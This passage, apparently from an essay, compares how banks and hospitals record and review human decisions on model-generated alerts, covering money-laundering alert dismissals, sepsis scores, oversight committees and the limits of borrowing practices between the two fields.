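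> The alert was for cash deposits of $38,000 in the first week of July, against a usual $9,000. I am not filing a report because the customer sells fireworks and deposits rose by a similar amount last July.

The second sentence gives a reviewer a fact to check, like the seizure in the note about the sepsis alert. It also takes little time to write, which matters because a team whose alerts are right 18% of the time will dismiss more than four alerts for each one it should pursue.

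Banks have to explain the alerts they act on, so they may leave dismissed alerts unexplained, and these could include missed laundering. A bank could have analysts write one sentence explaining each dismissal and have a second analyst re-examine a random sample of the dismissed alerts. Medicine has the opposite gap. In their guidance, the medical boards ask for a note only when a physician departs from an AI's advice, so decisions to follow the advice may go unexplained.

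### What hospitals and banks could copy from each other

Hospitals could copy effective challenge, because a committee that tests a sepsis score has little effect if it can't make the hospital change the threshold or switch the score off. They could also copy the retailer's third option, which lets an analyst pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague instead of accepting or rejecting the model's output. If hospitals told patients which facts had led to a decision, as lenders do in letters to refused borrowers, patients could point out any that were wrong.

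Three analysts are too few to establish whether explanations help, so banks could run trials with dozens of professionals, as is common in medicine. They could also record the officer's own view before she sees the score, at least for a random sample of cases.

Some lending and fraud practices don't transfer to medicine. A bank can lend to a few people it expects to default because it is mostly risking its own money, but a hospital can't withhold antibiotics from patients it believes have sepsis to check whether it was right. A merchant can accept some missed fraud if doing so saves enough sales elsewhere, but a clinician owes each patient proper care, however well other patients do. Fraudsters also change their methods when they learn how a model detects them, so a successful fraud score can become less accurate, and a bank has reason to keep some of its explanations secret. Sepsis doesn't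 change to avoid detection.
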